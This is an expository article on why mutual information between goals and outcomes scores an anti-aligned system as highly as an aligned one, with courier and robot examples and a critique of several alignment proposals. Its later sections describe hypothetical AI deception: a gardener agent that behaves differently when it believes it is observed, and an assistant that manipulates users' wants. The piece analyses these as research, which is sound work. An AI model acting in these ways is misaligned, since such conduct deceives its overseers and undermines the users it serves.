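# Why mutual information between goals and outcomes cannot tell alignment from anti-alignment

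## Scoring a system by the information its outcomes carry about its goal

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much knowing one uncertain thing helps in predicting another, usually in bits. In research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, several authors use it to score a system's behaviour. The score measures how much an observer who sees the outcomes could infer about the goal the system ought to serve. These authors treat a high score as a sign of success, but a system that reliably produces the opposite of what people want can score just as high, because its outcomes also reveal the goal.

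"Alignment" has several senses in the literature. Here, an AI system is aligned if it does what we want it to do, a sense that Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) call task reliability in *Position*.

### Entropy and mutual information

In a simple example, a courier has four possible destinations, two on each bank of a river. Each day the sender names one of them, and over the year all four are named equally often. The named destination is the goal variable, G, which represents the intended goal and counts as random because it varies from case to case. The place where the parcel ends up is the outcome, S, the state of the world that the system brings about. Lowercase g and s stand for a particular goal and outcome, and p stands for a probability.

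An observer who has not seen today's address is uncertain about G. Entropy puts a number on that uncertainty:

H(G) = − Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

The sum runs over all goals. Each of the four addresses has probability 1/4, and log₂(1/4) is −2, so the entropy is 2 bits. That is also the number of yes-or-no questions the observer would need in order to find the address (which bank, then which of the two houses). Now let the observer learn where the parcel went. The uncertainty that remains on average is the conditional entropy, H(G|S), where the bar means "given". Mutual information is the difference between the two:

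I(G;S) = H(G) − H(G|S) = Σ p(g,s) log₂ [ p(g,s) / (p(g) p(s)) ]

In the second form, p(g,s) is how often a goal and an outcome occur together, and p(g) p(s) is how often they would occur together if they were independent. The formula is symmetric in G and S, so an observer learns as much about the goal from the outcome as about the outcome from the goal. Mutual information is zero exactly when G and S are independent, and it never exceeds H(G).

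| Courier | H(G) | H(G\|S) | I(G;S) | Share of parcels at the right address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always delivers correctly | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
| Reads only the bank of the river, then tosses a coin | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| Ignores the address and always drives to the same house | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1/4 |

For the first courier, only four of the sixteen pairs of address and destination occur, each with probability 1/4. If address and destination were independent, each pair would have probability 1/16. The ratio is 4, its base-2 logarithm is 2, and the four terms of 1/4 × 2 add up to 2 bits. For the courier who ignores the address, the ratio is 1 for every pair that occurs, so every logarithm is 0 and the sum is 0 bits.

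### Why the goal has to vary

Suppose the sender has a single customer. The observer then knows the goal before anything happens, so H(G) is zero, and so is the score, which cannot exceed H(G). A courier who delivers every parcel and one who throws every parcel into the river both score zero. A single delivery has no score either, for the same reason. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) study the information between a person's goal and the whole course of events that follows from pursuing it. They call it goal revelation and describe it as a property of an ensemble, meaning that it depends on what the person would do under each possible goal.

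The definition therefore includes the prior, the probabilities of the goals. If 97 percent of the parcels go to one house and one percent to each of the others, H(G) drops to 0.24 bits, and so does the score of a flawless courier. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat the prior as belonging to whoever wants to infer the goal. It may express a designer's ignorance or be a frequency taken from records of past use. In both cases, a score means little unless it is reported with its maximum, H(G).

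A score far below the ceiling does not necessarily mean the system is poor, either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random situations with eight possible actions and five equally likely goals, which puts the ceiling at 2.32 bits. The simulated person always took the action most likely to reach the goal, yet the outcomes carried only 0.50 bits about the goal on average. Noise between action and outcome removed 1.69 bits, and another 0.14 were lost because two goals sometimes shared the same best action. If a hundred goals led to only two distinguishable ways of acting, for example, no observer could learn more than one bit about the goal.

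### Utility, chance level and the direction of a system

Whether the courier does well is a separate matter, and it takes one more ingredient. Utility, u(g,s), states how good outcome s is when the goal is g. For the courier it is 1 if the parcel reaches the right house and 0 if it does not. Goal achievement is the average utility that a system obtains over the goals it receives:

goal achievement = Σ p(g,s) u(g,s)

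The natural point of comparison is the chance level, the goal achievement of a system whose outcomes are independent of the goal:

chance level = Σ p(g) p(s) u(g,s)

Here the outcomes keep their frequencies but are independent of the goal. For the courier this comes to 1/4, whichever houses he prefers to visit.

From here on, an aligned system is one that brings about the outcome with the highest utility for each goal. An anti-aligned system achieves its goals systematically less than chance would, and the extreme case is the minimiser, which always picks the worst available outcome. An indifferent system performs at the chance level. The courier who ignores the address is one example, but a courier who delivers correctly to one house and rotates the parcels for the other three also scores 1/4, the chance level. Many real systems fall between these types, like the courier who always gets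 the bank of the river right but gets the house right only half the time.

Goal achievement and mutual information both compare how often each pair of goal and outcome occurs with how often it would occur if goals and outcomes were independent. Goal achievement also weights each pair by its utility, u(g,s), which the formula for I(G;S) does not include.

### Who has used such scores

Researchers have used this quantity for quite different purposes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues survey earlier objectives that maximise this type of information and others that minimise it. Strouse and co-workers, for instance, add it to an artificial agent's objective to make the agent's intentions readable and subtract it to hide them. Other researchers let an agent invent its own goals and reward it for behaving distinguishably under each, which yields a repertoire of skills. In both cases, the value can be high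 without anyone getting what they wanted.

The first version of *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) measures alignment by the mutual information between a specification, meaning the rules or learned preferences a system uses to decide what is harmful, and the true division of cases into harmful and harmless. Young divides this mutual information by the entropy of the true division and calls the result the safety-capability ratio. Young treats a system with a higher ratio as better aligned and one with a lower ratio as more dangerous. In the paper's example, people label 1,000 medical triage cases, and the labels have an entropy of 0.8 bits. A system whose predictions share 0.4 bits of information with the labels falls 0.4 bits short. Young also argues that the ratio must always stay below one, because harm is external to the specification and so contains information that the specification lacks.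 This argument is weak because two separate things can match exactly, as a list and its copy do.

A later version considers goals instead of harm and uses four variables: H, the human's intended goal; A, the agent's actual goal; B, the agent's behaviour; and O, whether the agent perceives an observer. (H also denotes entropy, so H(H) is the entropy of the human's goal.) An ideally aligned system must meet three conditions. First, I(H;A) is close to H(H), which means that the agent's goal leaves almost no uncertainty about the human's. Second, I(A;B) is high, so the agent's behaviour reflects its actual goal. Third, I(A;B) stays high whether or not the agent perceives an observer.

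The framework is meant to distinguish two failures that can look identical from outside. In goal drift, the agent sincerely pursues a goal that has diverged from the human's, and I(H;A) falls. In deceptive alignment, the agent conceals its goal under observation, so I(A;B) is much lower when O = 1 than when O = 0. Young concedes that nobody can read a large language model's goals directly and that measuring these quantities in one remains a substantial challenge.

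As a first step, Young proposes a small experiment with a simulated agent called the Cunning Collector, but reports no results. The agent moves around a grid collecting items, and humans intend it to gather those of type G. Items of type S give it a larger reward, but only in "deployment mode", when no evaluation is running. A capable agent should learn to gather G under evaluation and S otherwise. Young predicts that I(H;A) will be low for this agent, unlike for a perfectly aligned one, and that I(A;B) will be low under evaluation and high in deployment.

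Positive mutual information requires goals to vary, but the intended goal in the Cunning Collector is always "collect G", so H(H) is zero and I(H;A) is zero for every agent, including a perfectly aligned one. If the agent's own goal is always "collect S", then I(A;B) is zero in both modes for the same reason. The predicted signatures could only appear if the experimenter changed the intended item from episode to episode and trained agents with different goals of their own. Young's conditions apply to populations of goals, so they don't cover the single deceptive agent that motivates them.

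Daniel Salami proposed a related score in *Using Information Theory to tackle AI Alignment*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Salami would have an AI reduce the errors that separate what people want from what happens, instead of taking the usual approach of inferring what people want from their behaviour. Human values and the current state of the world together determine an ideal next state, which mistakes and accidents then distort into the actual next state. The ideal state can't be observed, so Salami uses the data processing inequality, a theorem that says information can be lost along a chain of steps but never gained. By this theorem, the information between the current state and the actual next state, both observable, cannot exceed the information between the ideal next state and the actual one. Raising the first quantity should therefore raise the second. The proposed objective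 is I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁), the mutual information between successive states, given the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions).

A commenter objected that mutual information is very far from what people ordinarily mean by error. If each state determines the next, the mutual information between them is as high as it can be, however bad the next state is. (This also requires that different states have different successors; if every state leads to the same one, the mutual information is zero.) The commenter added that living people are harder to predict than dead ones, so an AI with this objective would have a reason to kill people. Salami replied that the objective equals H(Sₜ₊₁) − H(Sₜ₊₁|Sₜ). The second term does reward predictability, but the first rewards a wide variety of states, which should help offset this.

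The commenter has the stronger argument. Variety rules out a frozen world, but many varied and predictable worlds are terrible. The inequality is sound, but Salami then wrongly takes high information between the ideal and the actual state to mean that the two are close. The commenter recommended penalizing departures from a policy that people already know to be safe. Salami doubted that anyone could define a safe policy for every situation, which is a fair reply and also explains why an objective without human input looked attractive. The post offers no experimental support, because Salami withdrew its experiments after finding a mistake in the implementation, and it presents the argument as a hypothesis.

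### What makes the score attractive

Much of the score's appeal is that it needs no reward function, the numerical rule that rates how good each outcome is for a learning system. Writing such a rule is hard, and collecting human judgements to replace it is expensive. In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) trained language models to raise the mutual information between written principles and the models' answers, given the user's query, without anyone marking answers as better or worse. The procedure generates answers under several sets of principles, including opposites of the desired ones, and trains the model to make each answer more probable under the set used to generate it than under the others.

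After three rounds of this, GPT-4 compared answers from the trained model, Mistral 7B, with those from the original and picked the trained model's in 66 percent of cases on helpfulness queries and 77 percent on harmlessness queries. Two features of the set-up help explain these good results for a method without labels. Fränken and colleagues assume that the pretrained model already weakly links a principle to the behaviour that would fulfil it, and their training strengthens that link. The evidence of improvement also comes from outside the score, because GPT-4 compared the answers with the principles themselves.

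Designers of systems that assist people would also like to avoid guessing at rewards. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers et al. have an assistant maximise the mutual information between a person's actions and later states of the world, so that the person's choices make a difference whatever the person wants. Reddy, Levine and Dragan trained an interface on a similar quantity, the mutual information between a user's commands and the next state.

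The score can also save much testing. In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied whether robots respond when a user changes the instruction halfway through a task. They often do not. For example, a robot on its way to close the oven may still close it after the user asks for the bowl to be put in the sink instead. Three robot models that each completed more than 90 percent of their tasks in isolation succeeded in only 25 to 40 percent of cases after such a switch. Measuring this by trial takes ten runs for every combination of old task, new task and moment of switching, so ten tasks with one switching moment each require 900 runs. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate the mutual information between the instruction and the robot's next action, given the state, and use low values to find the moments when the robot ignores the instruction. They report a strong correlation between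 this estimate and success after a switch. The robots could already do each task, so one that reacted to the new instruction at all probably reacted in the right way.

Bits also provide a common unit for different tasks. A correctly delivered parcel and a well-written summary have no natural common scale, but the information each carries about its goal can be measured in bits, and dividing by H(G) gives that information as a fraction of its maximum. How much a bit contributes to goal achievement is a separate question, on which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy have proved a bound for specifications. Some papers use only the vocabulary of information theory. *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026) describes well-organised prompts as a way to increase the mutual information between a user's intent and a model's output, but it offers this as an analogy and does not compute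 mutual information in its experiments.

Mutual information is difficult to compute outside small examples like the courier, where a tally of addresses and destinations is enough. *InfoPO* (2025), which builds a training objective for language models on mutual information, notes that exact values are available only in a few special cases. Fränken and colleagues therefore use a lower bound.

Finally, mutual information is positive whenever two variables are dependent, whatever form the dependence takes. Suppose a robot receives one of three instructions, equally often: move one metre to the left, stay put, or move one metre to the right. It stays put when told to and goes right in both other cases. If left is coded as −1, staying put as 0 and right as +1, the ordinary correlation between instruction and final position is exactly zero. The mutual information is 0.92 bits, because an observer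 who sees where the robot ended up can tell whether it was told to stay or to move. The calculation uses only the frequencies with which instructions and positions occur together, so the positions need no numerical values, order or distances.

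## Why renaming the outcomes leaves the score unchanged

Suppose the courier has a misprinted map of the four houses, so he takes parcels for house A to B, those for B to C, those for C to D and those for D to A. No parcel arrives where it should, yet his score is 2 bits, the same as that of a courier who always delivers correctly, because anyone who knows his habit can tell from where a parcel ended up which house the sender named. A short proof shows that, for every system, any one-to-one renaming of the outcomes leaves the score unchanged.

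### The proof

The proof starts from a table of joint probabilities, with one row for each goal, one column for each outcome and p(g,s) in each cell. Each row adds up to the probability of its goal, p(g), and each column to the probability of its outcome, p(s). Mutual information is a sum with one term for each cell, and each term depends only on the number in the cell and the totals of its row and column, not on the row and column headings.

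A relabeling is a one-to-one renaming of the outcomes, so anyone with the list of new names can recover the old ones. Call it f, so that outcome s becomes f(s). In the table, the whole column for s moves to the heading f(s) and takes its total with it. The columns change places, but every number in them stays the same. The sum therefore has the same terms in a different order:

I(G;f(S)) = I(G;S) for every one-to-one f

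Renaming the goals reorders the rows instead, with the same result.

The data processing inequality gives a second proof. The new name f(S) depends on the goal only through S, so it cannot carry more information about the goal than S does: I(G;f(S)) ≤ I(G;S). Because f is one-to-one, its inverse turns f(S) back into S. Applying the same inequality to the inverse gives I(G;S) ≤ I(G;f(S)), so the two quantities are equal. If f merges outcomes, it has no inverse, and only the first inequality is guaranteed. For example, an observer who records only which bank of the river the flawless courier left the parcel on gets 1 bit of information about the address instead of 2.

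The result also holds for outcomes on a continuous scale, such as the position of a robot arm. Stretching or squeezing the scale multiplies the probability density at each point by some factor. The appendix to *Estimating Mutual Information* shows that, for smooth maps, the same factors appear in the joint density and in the product of the separate densities, so they cancel when one is divided by the other. *Beyond Normal* (2023) proves the result for all continuous one-to-one maps. A robot arm that moves to the mirror image of every target therefore has the same mutual information with its targets as an equally precise arm that moves to the targets themselves.

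Unlike the score, goal achievement can change when the outcomes are renamed, because it multiplies each cell by u(g,s), a utility that depends on both the row and column headings. Swapping the columns pairs each probability with a different utility. The courier with the misprinted map has the same probabilities in his table as the flawless courier, but they are all in cells where the utility is 0, so his goal achievement is 0 instead of 1. Since two systems with the same score can have different goal achievement, no formula can recover goal achievement from the score alone, except when the score is zero, which guarantees chance-level performance.

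Changing the names of the outcomes harms no one if it happens only on paper. If an observer writes "B" for house A, the utilities move along with the names, and every parcel still reaches the right person. The courier with the misprinted map takes the parcels to the wrong houses, while the people waiting for them stay where they are. Both changes have the same effect on the table of probabilities, so the score is the same in both cases.

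### Two goals and a U-shaped curve

In a case with only two houses, east and west, the sender names each equally often. One courier delivers to the correct house 90 percent of the time and another does so 10 percent of the time, whichever house the sender names.

| Courier | Address | Parcel ends up east | Parcel ends up west |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | East | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| | West | 0.05 | 0.45 |
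| Right 10% of the time | East | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| | West | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Every row and column total is 0.5, so each cell would be 0.25 if goals and outcomes were independent. For both couriers, two cells are 0.45, or 1.8 times that value, and two are 0.05, or 0.2 times that value. Both couriers therefore have the same mutual information, 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits.

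For a courier with success rate q, the formula becomes:

I(G;S) = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

Replacing q with 1 − q only swaps the last two terms. The score plotted against the success rate is a U-shaped curve, with a minimum of zero at 50 percent and a maximum of 1 bit at 0 and 100 percent.

| Success rate | 0% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
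| I(G;S) in bits | 1 | 0.531 | 0.189 | 0.029 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.189 | 0.531 | 1 |

With two goals and two outcomes, exchanging the outcomes always turns a success rate of q into 1 − q and leaves the score unchanged. This holds even if one goal is more common than the other or the courier errs more often on one of them, although those differences would change the exact shape of the curve relating the score to the success rate.

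The curve matters most when developers train a system to raise the score. The curve's slope is log₂ [q/(1 − q)], which is negative when the success rate q is below 50 percent. Suppose a delivery robot starts with a success rate of 45 percent and training proceeds in small steps that each raise the score. Each step lowers the success rate, and the robot ends up delivering every parcel to the wrong house with a perfect score of 1 bit. A robot that starts at 55 percent ends up delivering every parcel correctly. A developer who watches only the score sees the same steady improvement in both cases. Small steps cannot raise the first robot's success rate above 50 percent, because it would have to pass through 50 percent, where the score is zero.

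An untrained system may well start near the middle, where the curve is almost flat. Going from 50 to 51 percent adds only 0.0003 bits, while going from 98 to 99 percent adds 0.06 bits, about two hundred times as much. Errors in estimating the score can easily exceed the small differences near the middle, so the system may end up on either side by chance. The weak link that Fränken and colleagues assume in a pretrained model would mean that it starts on the right-hand side of the U.

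### Counting the relabelings

With more goals, a system can get a perfect score in many more ways. If a courier has four parcels for four houses, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 one-to-one maps from addresses to destinations. A courier who always follows the same map scores 2 bits, whichever one it is.

| Addresses served correctly | Number of maps | Goal achievement | I(G;S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 bits |
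| 3 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 6 | 1/2 | 2 bits |
| 1 | 8 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 bits |

Of the 24 maps, one has all four addresses right, six have two right, eight have one right, and nine have none right. No map has exactly three right, because the fourth parcel would then have only its own house left to go to. Across all 24 maps, 4 + 12 + 8 = 24 of the 96 deliveries are correct, an average of one in four, which is the chance level.

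This is no accident of the courier's all-or-nothing utility. Take n goals, n outcomes and any utility at all, including one that gives partial credit for a near miss. Now pick one goal, g. Of the n! one-to-one maps, exactly (n − 1)! send g to any particular outcome, so g meets each outcome in a fraction 1/n of the maps. Averaged over the maps, the utility for that goal is the plain average of u(g,s) over all outcomes. Weighting the goals by their probabilities gives:

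average goal achievement over all maps = Σ p(g) (1/n) Σ u(g,s)

where the second sum runs over all outcomes. If the goals are equally common, every one-to-one map also makes the outcomes equally common, so p(s) = 1/n and the right-hand side is the chance level. If some goals are more common than others, the frequencies of the outcomes differ from map to map, but each outcome's frequency still averages 1/n over all the maps. The average goal achievement then equals the average chance level.

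The same argument works for imperfect systems. A courier who always goes to the correct bank of the river, but tosses a coin to choose between the two destinations there, scores 1 bit. Each of the 24 relabelings of his destinations produces a courier who also scores 1 bit, and on average these couriers reach the right destination 1/4 of the time. A score of any size is therefore compatible with a set of systems whose average performance is no better than chance.

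With ten goals, 3,628,800 maps have a perfect score. Only one of them is fully right, and 1,334,961, about 37 percent, are never right. An observer who learns that a system has a perfect score, and has no reason to think one map more likely than another, should expect it to get one case in ten right. In practice, people often do have a reason that isn't part of the score. They may know that the system was useful yesterday or that its makers trained it on correct examples.

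Further training on the score does not correct a system that has settled on the wrong map, because its score is already perfect. Suppose a courier delivers correctly to two of the four houses and swaps the parcels for the other two. If he gradually swapped them less often, he would reach a halfway point where he delivered those two parcels at random, and his score would have dropped from 2 bits to 1.5. Training that rewards only the score would push him back towards one of the two maps, without favouring the correct one.

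### An agent with the opposite goal

The relabeling argument applies directly to the conditions that Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, expects an ideally aligned system to meet. Young illustrates goal drift with an AI gardener whose owner wants native plants in a natural arrangement. The gardener's idea of beauty has drifted towards symmetry and bright colours, so it openly plants imported tulips in hexagonal patterns. Suppose this gardener works for many owners, half wanting natural gardens and half geometric ones, and always adopts the opposite of each owner's goal.

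The owner's goal, H, then has an entropy of 1 bit. The gardener's goal, A, determines the owner's, so I(H;A) is also 1 bit and the first condition holds. The gardener's behaviour, B, always follows its own goal, so I(A;B) equals H(A) and the second condition holds too. Young writes the third condition as I(B;O|A) ≈ 0, meaning that, for a given goal, the agent behaves the same way whether or not it perceives an observer (O). The gardener does behave the same way in both cases, so it meets all three conditions even though no owner gets the garden they wanted.

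Young expects an aligned system to meet the three conditions but does not claim that meeting them proves alignment, and the example is consistent with this. Young also claims that goal drift implies an I(H;A) far below H(H). The example contradicts this claim, because the gardener's goal has drifted as far from the owner's as it can and I(H;A) is still at its maximum. A low I(H;A) shows that the agent's goal differs from the human's, but the goals can also differ when I(H;A) is high.

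I(A;B) also fails to reveal deception by a gardener that plants what the owner wants when it perceives an observer and the opposite, its own goal, when it does not. Young expects deception to appear as a fall in I(A;B) under observation, but here I(A;B) is 1 bit either way. Under observation, the planting is always the opposite of the gardener's goal, so it identifies that goal as reliably as the planting does when nobody is watching.

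I(B;O|A) does detect this deception. When the gardener's goal is held fixed, the planting depends entirely on whether someone is watching, so I(B;O|A) is 1 bit if someone is watching half the time. Within Young's framework, this is the safer quantity to check, but it requires records of what the agent does when it believes nobody is looking. Young acknowledges that people can directly see only what the agent does under observation.

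### Whether outcomes follow goals or goals follow outcomes

Mutual information is symmetric, I(G;S) = I(S;G), so which of the two variables responds to the other also cannot be determined from the score. Suppose a courier drops each parcel wherever he likes, then persuades the sender that this was the right house all along. The sender changes the address in the order book until every address matches its destination. The score is 2 bits, and goal achievement calculated from the order book is also perfect. An AI assistant could produce the same pattern by persuading its users to want whatever it was going to do anyway.

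The match could also have a common cause. If the sender and courier follow the same weekly timetable, addresses and destinations will agree even if the courier never reads an address.

An experiment can separate these cases. Suppose someone rolls dice each morning to choose the address and locks the record away. The courier's plans and the timetable can't affect the address, so any remaining information between address and destination must come from the courier's response to the address. Young concedes that the information-theoretic framework captures only correlations, and suggests adding causal models. But the experiment does not solve the first problem. The courier with the misprinted map would still score 2 bits because he responds to every address, even though he responds wrongly.

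*A New Class of Nonsymmetric Multivariate Dependence Measures* (2015) drops the symmetry for a different reason, which is that complete dependence, unlike independence, is not symmetric. Suppose each of the four houses has two doors, and a courier who always finds the right house tosses a coin to choose the door. The door reveals the address completely, but the address leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the door. Mutual information is 2 bits in both directions, but a nonsymmetric measure can give different values for the two directions. It measures how well one variable predicts the other, so it does not replace the experiment with the dice.

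### Measures of dependence and measures of concordance

In some fields, people want a score that ignores names. Suppose two programs sort the same photographs into two groups, and what one calls group 1 the other calls group 2. The programs agree completely, and a sensible measure of agreement should reflect this. For this reason, *Improved mutual information measure for classification and community detection* (2019) calls invariance to renaming "a particularly nice feature" of mutual information. Researchers who look for communities in networks commonly use mutual information to compare the groups an algorithm finds with the true ones. The documentation for *sklearn.metrics.mutual_info_score*, a function in the machine learning library scikit-learn, also states that permuting the labels does not change the result.

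Young's safety-capability ratio compares a system's division of cases into harmful and harmless with the true division. The labels matter in this task, although it looks similar to the previous one. A medical triage system that marks every harmful case as harmless and every harmless case as harmful still separates the two groups perfectly, so its ratio is 1, the highest possible value.

This invariance is also useful to people testing whether two quantities are related at all, because the answer should not depend on whether they record an income in euros or as a logarithm. *Nonparametric independence testing via mutual information* (2017) lists invariance under smooth, invertible transformations as an advantage of mutual information and notes that correlation-based measures generally lack it.

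The Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi made this invariance a formal requirement. Rényi (1959), in *On Measures of Dependence*, listed seven postulates for a number that measures how strongly two random variables depend on each other. The number should:

- exist for any two variables that are not constant;
- be the same whichever variable comes first;
- lie between 0 and 1;
- be 0 exactly when the variables are independent;
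- be 1 when one variable is a function of the other;
- stay the same under one-to-one transformations of either variable;
- equal the absolute value of the correlation coefficient when the variables have a joint normal distribution.

These postulates rule out negative values. The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to +1, and Rényi notes that only its absolute value fits the required range. Rényi examines the maximal correlation most closely, which is the highest correlation obtainable by recoding both variables in any way. Because recoding can reverse a scale, the maximal correlation is the same for a system that follows its goal and for one that does the opposite.

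Mutual information can exceed 1, but E. H. Linfoot proposed converting it to a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula √(1 − e^(−2I)), where I is in natural units instead of bits. Rényi states that the converted measure satisfies all seven postulates. Bell (1962), in *Mutual Information and Maximal Correlation as Measures of Dependence*, disagrees and writes that maximal correlation is the only measure Rényi considered that satisfies them all. The example of the flawless courier supports Bell. His destination is a function of the address, so the measure should be 1, but 2 bits convert to √(1 − 1/16), or about 0.97. Linfoot's formula always gives less than 1 when the variables have finitely many values. This disagreement doesn't affect the question of sign, because relabeling the outcomes leaves both measures unchanged.

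*Copula Correlation* (2013) recounts that Schweizer and Wolff (1981) thought Rényi's postulates were too strong. For continuous variables, they required invariance only under strictly monotone transformations, which always rise or always fall. A measure that meets this weaker requirement can change when the values are reshuffled arbitrarily, but it must stay the same when a scale is reversed. It would therefore give a robot arm that moves to the mirror image of each target the same value as an accurate one.

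Measures of concordance treat reversal in the opposite way. Scarsini (1984), in *On measures of concordance*, gave a set of axioms for them, which Edwards, Mikusiński and Taylor (2004), in *Measures of Concordance Determined by D4-Invariant Copulas*, restate for two continuous variables X and Y. Two observations are concordant if the one with the larger X also has the larger Y, and discordant if it has the smaller Y. A measure of concordance, κ, runs from −1 to +1 and equals 1 when a variable is paired with itself. Reversing either variable must change the sign:

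κ(−X,Y) = κ(X,−Y) = −κ(X,Y)

The accurate robot arm now gets +1 and the mirrored one gets −1. *Diversity of Bivariate Concordance Measures* (Manstavičius, 2022) lists Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau, two widely used rank correlations, among the measures that meet Scarsini's axioms.

A measure κ can satisfy both Rényi's invariance and Scarsini's change of sign only if it is always zero. Replacing X with −X is a one-to-one transformation, so Rényi's requirement gives κ(−X,Y) = κ(X,Y), while Scarsini's gives κ(−X,Y) = −κ(X,Y).

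A measure with a sign must also be zero for some dependent variables. For example, the coordinates X and Y of a point chosen at random from a disc centred on zero are dependent, because a point at the far right cannot also be near the top. Reflecting the disc from left to right reverses the sign of κ but leaves the distribution unchanged, so κ must be zero, even though mutual information is positive. The axioms therefore require κ to be zero when variables are independent, but do not require variables to be independent when κ is zero.

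Scarsini's axioms also require both variables to be ordered from small to large, and the courier's four houses have no such order. Reversing the list of addresses is one of 24 possible relabelings, and nothing in the table of probabilities identifies it as the opposite of correct delivery.

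## When a system that defeats its goal scores exactly as high as one that pursues it

A courier can get every address wrong and still have a perfect score, but the worst possible system does not always have one. Several goals may share the same worst outcome, and an observer who sees that outcome can't tell which of those goals the system was given.

This complication does not arise in the best-known illustrations. Corominas-Murtra, Fortuny and Solé (2010), in *Towards a mathematical theory of meaningful communication*, imagine a listener who always understands "fire" as "water" and "water" as "fire". The mutual information between what the speaker means and what the listener understands is at its maximum, although every message is misunderstood. Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, calls mutual information "sign-blind" because a deterministic inversion can be as predictable as a faithful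 response. Both points are correct, but they do not support the stronger claim that a minimiser always scores the same as a maximiser, the system that picks the best outcome for each goal.

Corominas-Murtra and colleagues also count how often a system with maximum information preserves the meaning. In their model, an encoder, a channel and a decoder each apply a one-to-one map to n items, which gives (n!)³ combinations, all with maximum information. They state that only n! of these preserve the meaning. The figure should be (n!)², because for any encoder and channel, exactly one decoder reverses their combined effect. With two items, fire and water, four of the eight combinations preserve the meaning. In general the share is one in n!, which matches the courier's one correct map out of 24.

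### The condition for a tie

Let b(g) be the best outcome for goal g and w(g) the worst, and suppose that each goal has only one of each. The maximiser always brings about b(g). Its outcome is certain once the goal is known, so its score is simply the entropy of its outcomes, H(b(G)). The minimiser's score is H(w(G)) for the same reason. The two tie exactly when

H(w(G)) = H(b(G))

A system that always produces the worst outcome for its goal scores the same as one that always produces the best only if the worst outcomes carry as much information about the goal as the best ones do. If every goal has a different best outcome, the two systems tie only if every goal also has a different worst outcome.

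Two different maps can have equal entropies by coincidence for one particular set of goal frequencies. The maximiser and minimiser tie for all frequencies only if any two goals that share a best outcome also share a worst one, and vice versa. Both maps then sort the goals into the same groups, so their entropies are equal. If two goals share a worst outcome but not a best one, and a sender names only those two, equally often, the maximiser scores 1 bit and the minimiser scores 0 bits.

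A simple property of the utility guarantees a tie. Suppose some relabeling f of the outcomes turns the utility into its negative, up to a constant c:

u(g,f(s)) = c − u(g,s) for every g and s

The better an outcome s is for a goal, the worse f(s) is for that goal, so the relabeling f sends each goal's best outcome to its worst. Relabeling doesn't change the score, so the minimiser gets the same score as the maximiser.

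This property also matters for imperfect systems. If a system's outcomes S become f(S), its goal achievement changes from v to c − v, and its chance level changes the same way. A system that beats chance by some margin therefore has a counterpart with the same score that falls short of chance by the same margin. The symmetrical U-shaped curve for two houses is an example with c = 1.

The property guarantees a tie, but ties can also occur without it. Suppose a parcel is worth 1 at the right house, 0 at two others and −10 at the house of the addressee's competitor. If each of the four addressees has a different competitor, the minimiser takes every parcel to the addressee's competitor and scores 2 bits, the same as the maximiser. Yet no relabeling reverses this utility, because each goal has one very bad outcome and none that is correspondingly good.

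### Utilities that multiply a goal by an outcome

The property holds whenever utility is the dot product of a goal direction and an outcome direction, and every possible outcome has an opposite. Suppose a rover receives a compass direction g, and its utility is the distance it travels in that direction. If s is its actual movement, and both are written as lists of coordinates, then u(g,s) = g·s, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Reversing the movement gives g·(−s) = −(g·s), so the relabeling is s → −s and the constant is zero. A rover that always drives the opposite way therefore has the same score as one that always drives the requested way. Likewise, a computer mouse with inverted controls has the same score as a normal one.

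The proof applies only if every available action has an available opposite. If a cliff prevents the rover from going south, it can't do the opposite of a request to go north, and the proof no longer applies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a small test problem that also fails this condition. A system chooses among eight actions, and the reward for each is a weighted sum of the action's features. Six actions use one set of features, three with a positive reward and three with a negative one. The other two use only a separate set of features, and the learned reward function ranks both above the other six. Neither can be the opposite of the other or of any of the six, so reversing an action's features does not always produce another available action.

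### Eight positions on a circle and on a line

Whether a system that defeats its goal scores as high as one that pursues it can depend on the shape of a track. Suppose a delivery robot serves eight stations, numbered 0 to 7, and is sent to each equally often. Its utility is minus the distance between the requested station and the one where it stops. A robot that always stops at the right station scores 3 bits of mutual information, with a mean distance of 0.

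On a circular track the worst stop is the station directly opposite, four steps away. Each station has a different opposite, so the minimiser also scores 3 bits, at a mean distance of 4. A random stop would be 2 steps away on average, since the eight possible distances from any station are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. Moving every stop halfway round the circle turns a distance d into 4 − d, so the circle meets the sufficient condition for an exact tie.

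On a straight track, the worst stop is always one of the two ends. The minimiser goes to station 7 for requests 0 to 3 and to station 0 for requests 4 to 7. Its stop gives only 1 bit of information, which is the half of the track the request came from. The mean distance is (7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7)/8 = 5.5. No relabeling can turn the maximiser into this robot, because the relabeling would have to map stations 0, 1, 2 and 3 all to station 7.

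A different robot on the straight track reads the numbers from the wrong end and stops at station 7 − g. Every request leads to a different stop, so the mutual information is still the full 3 bits. Its mean distance from the requested station is (7 + 5 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 5 + 7)/8 = 4, while a robot that visited all stations equally often regardless of the request would average 2.625. The mirror-image robot is therefore anti-aligned, but it is not the minimiser, because for request 3 it stops at station 4, only one step away.

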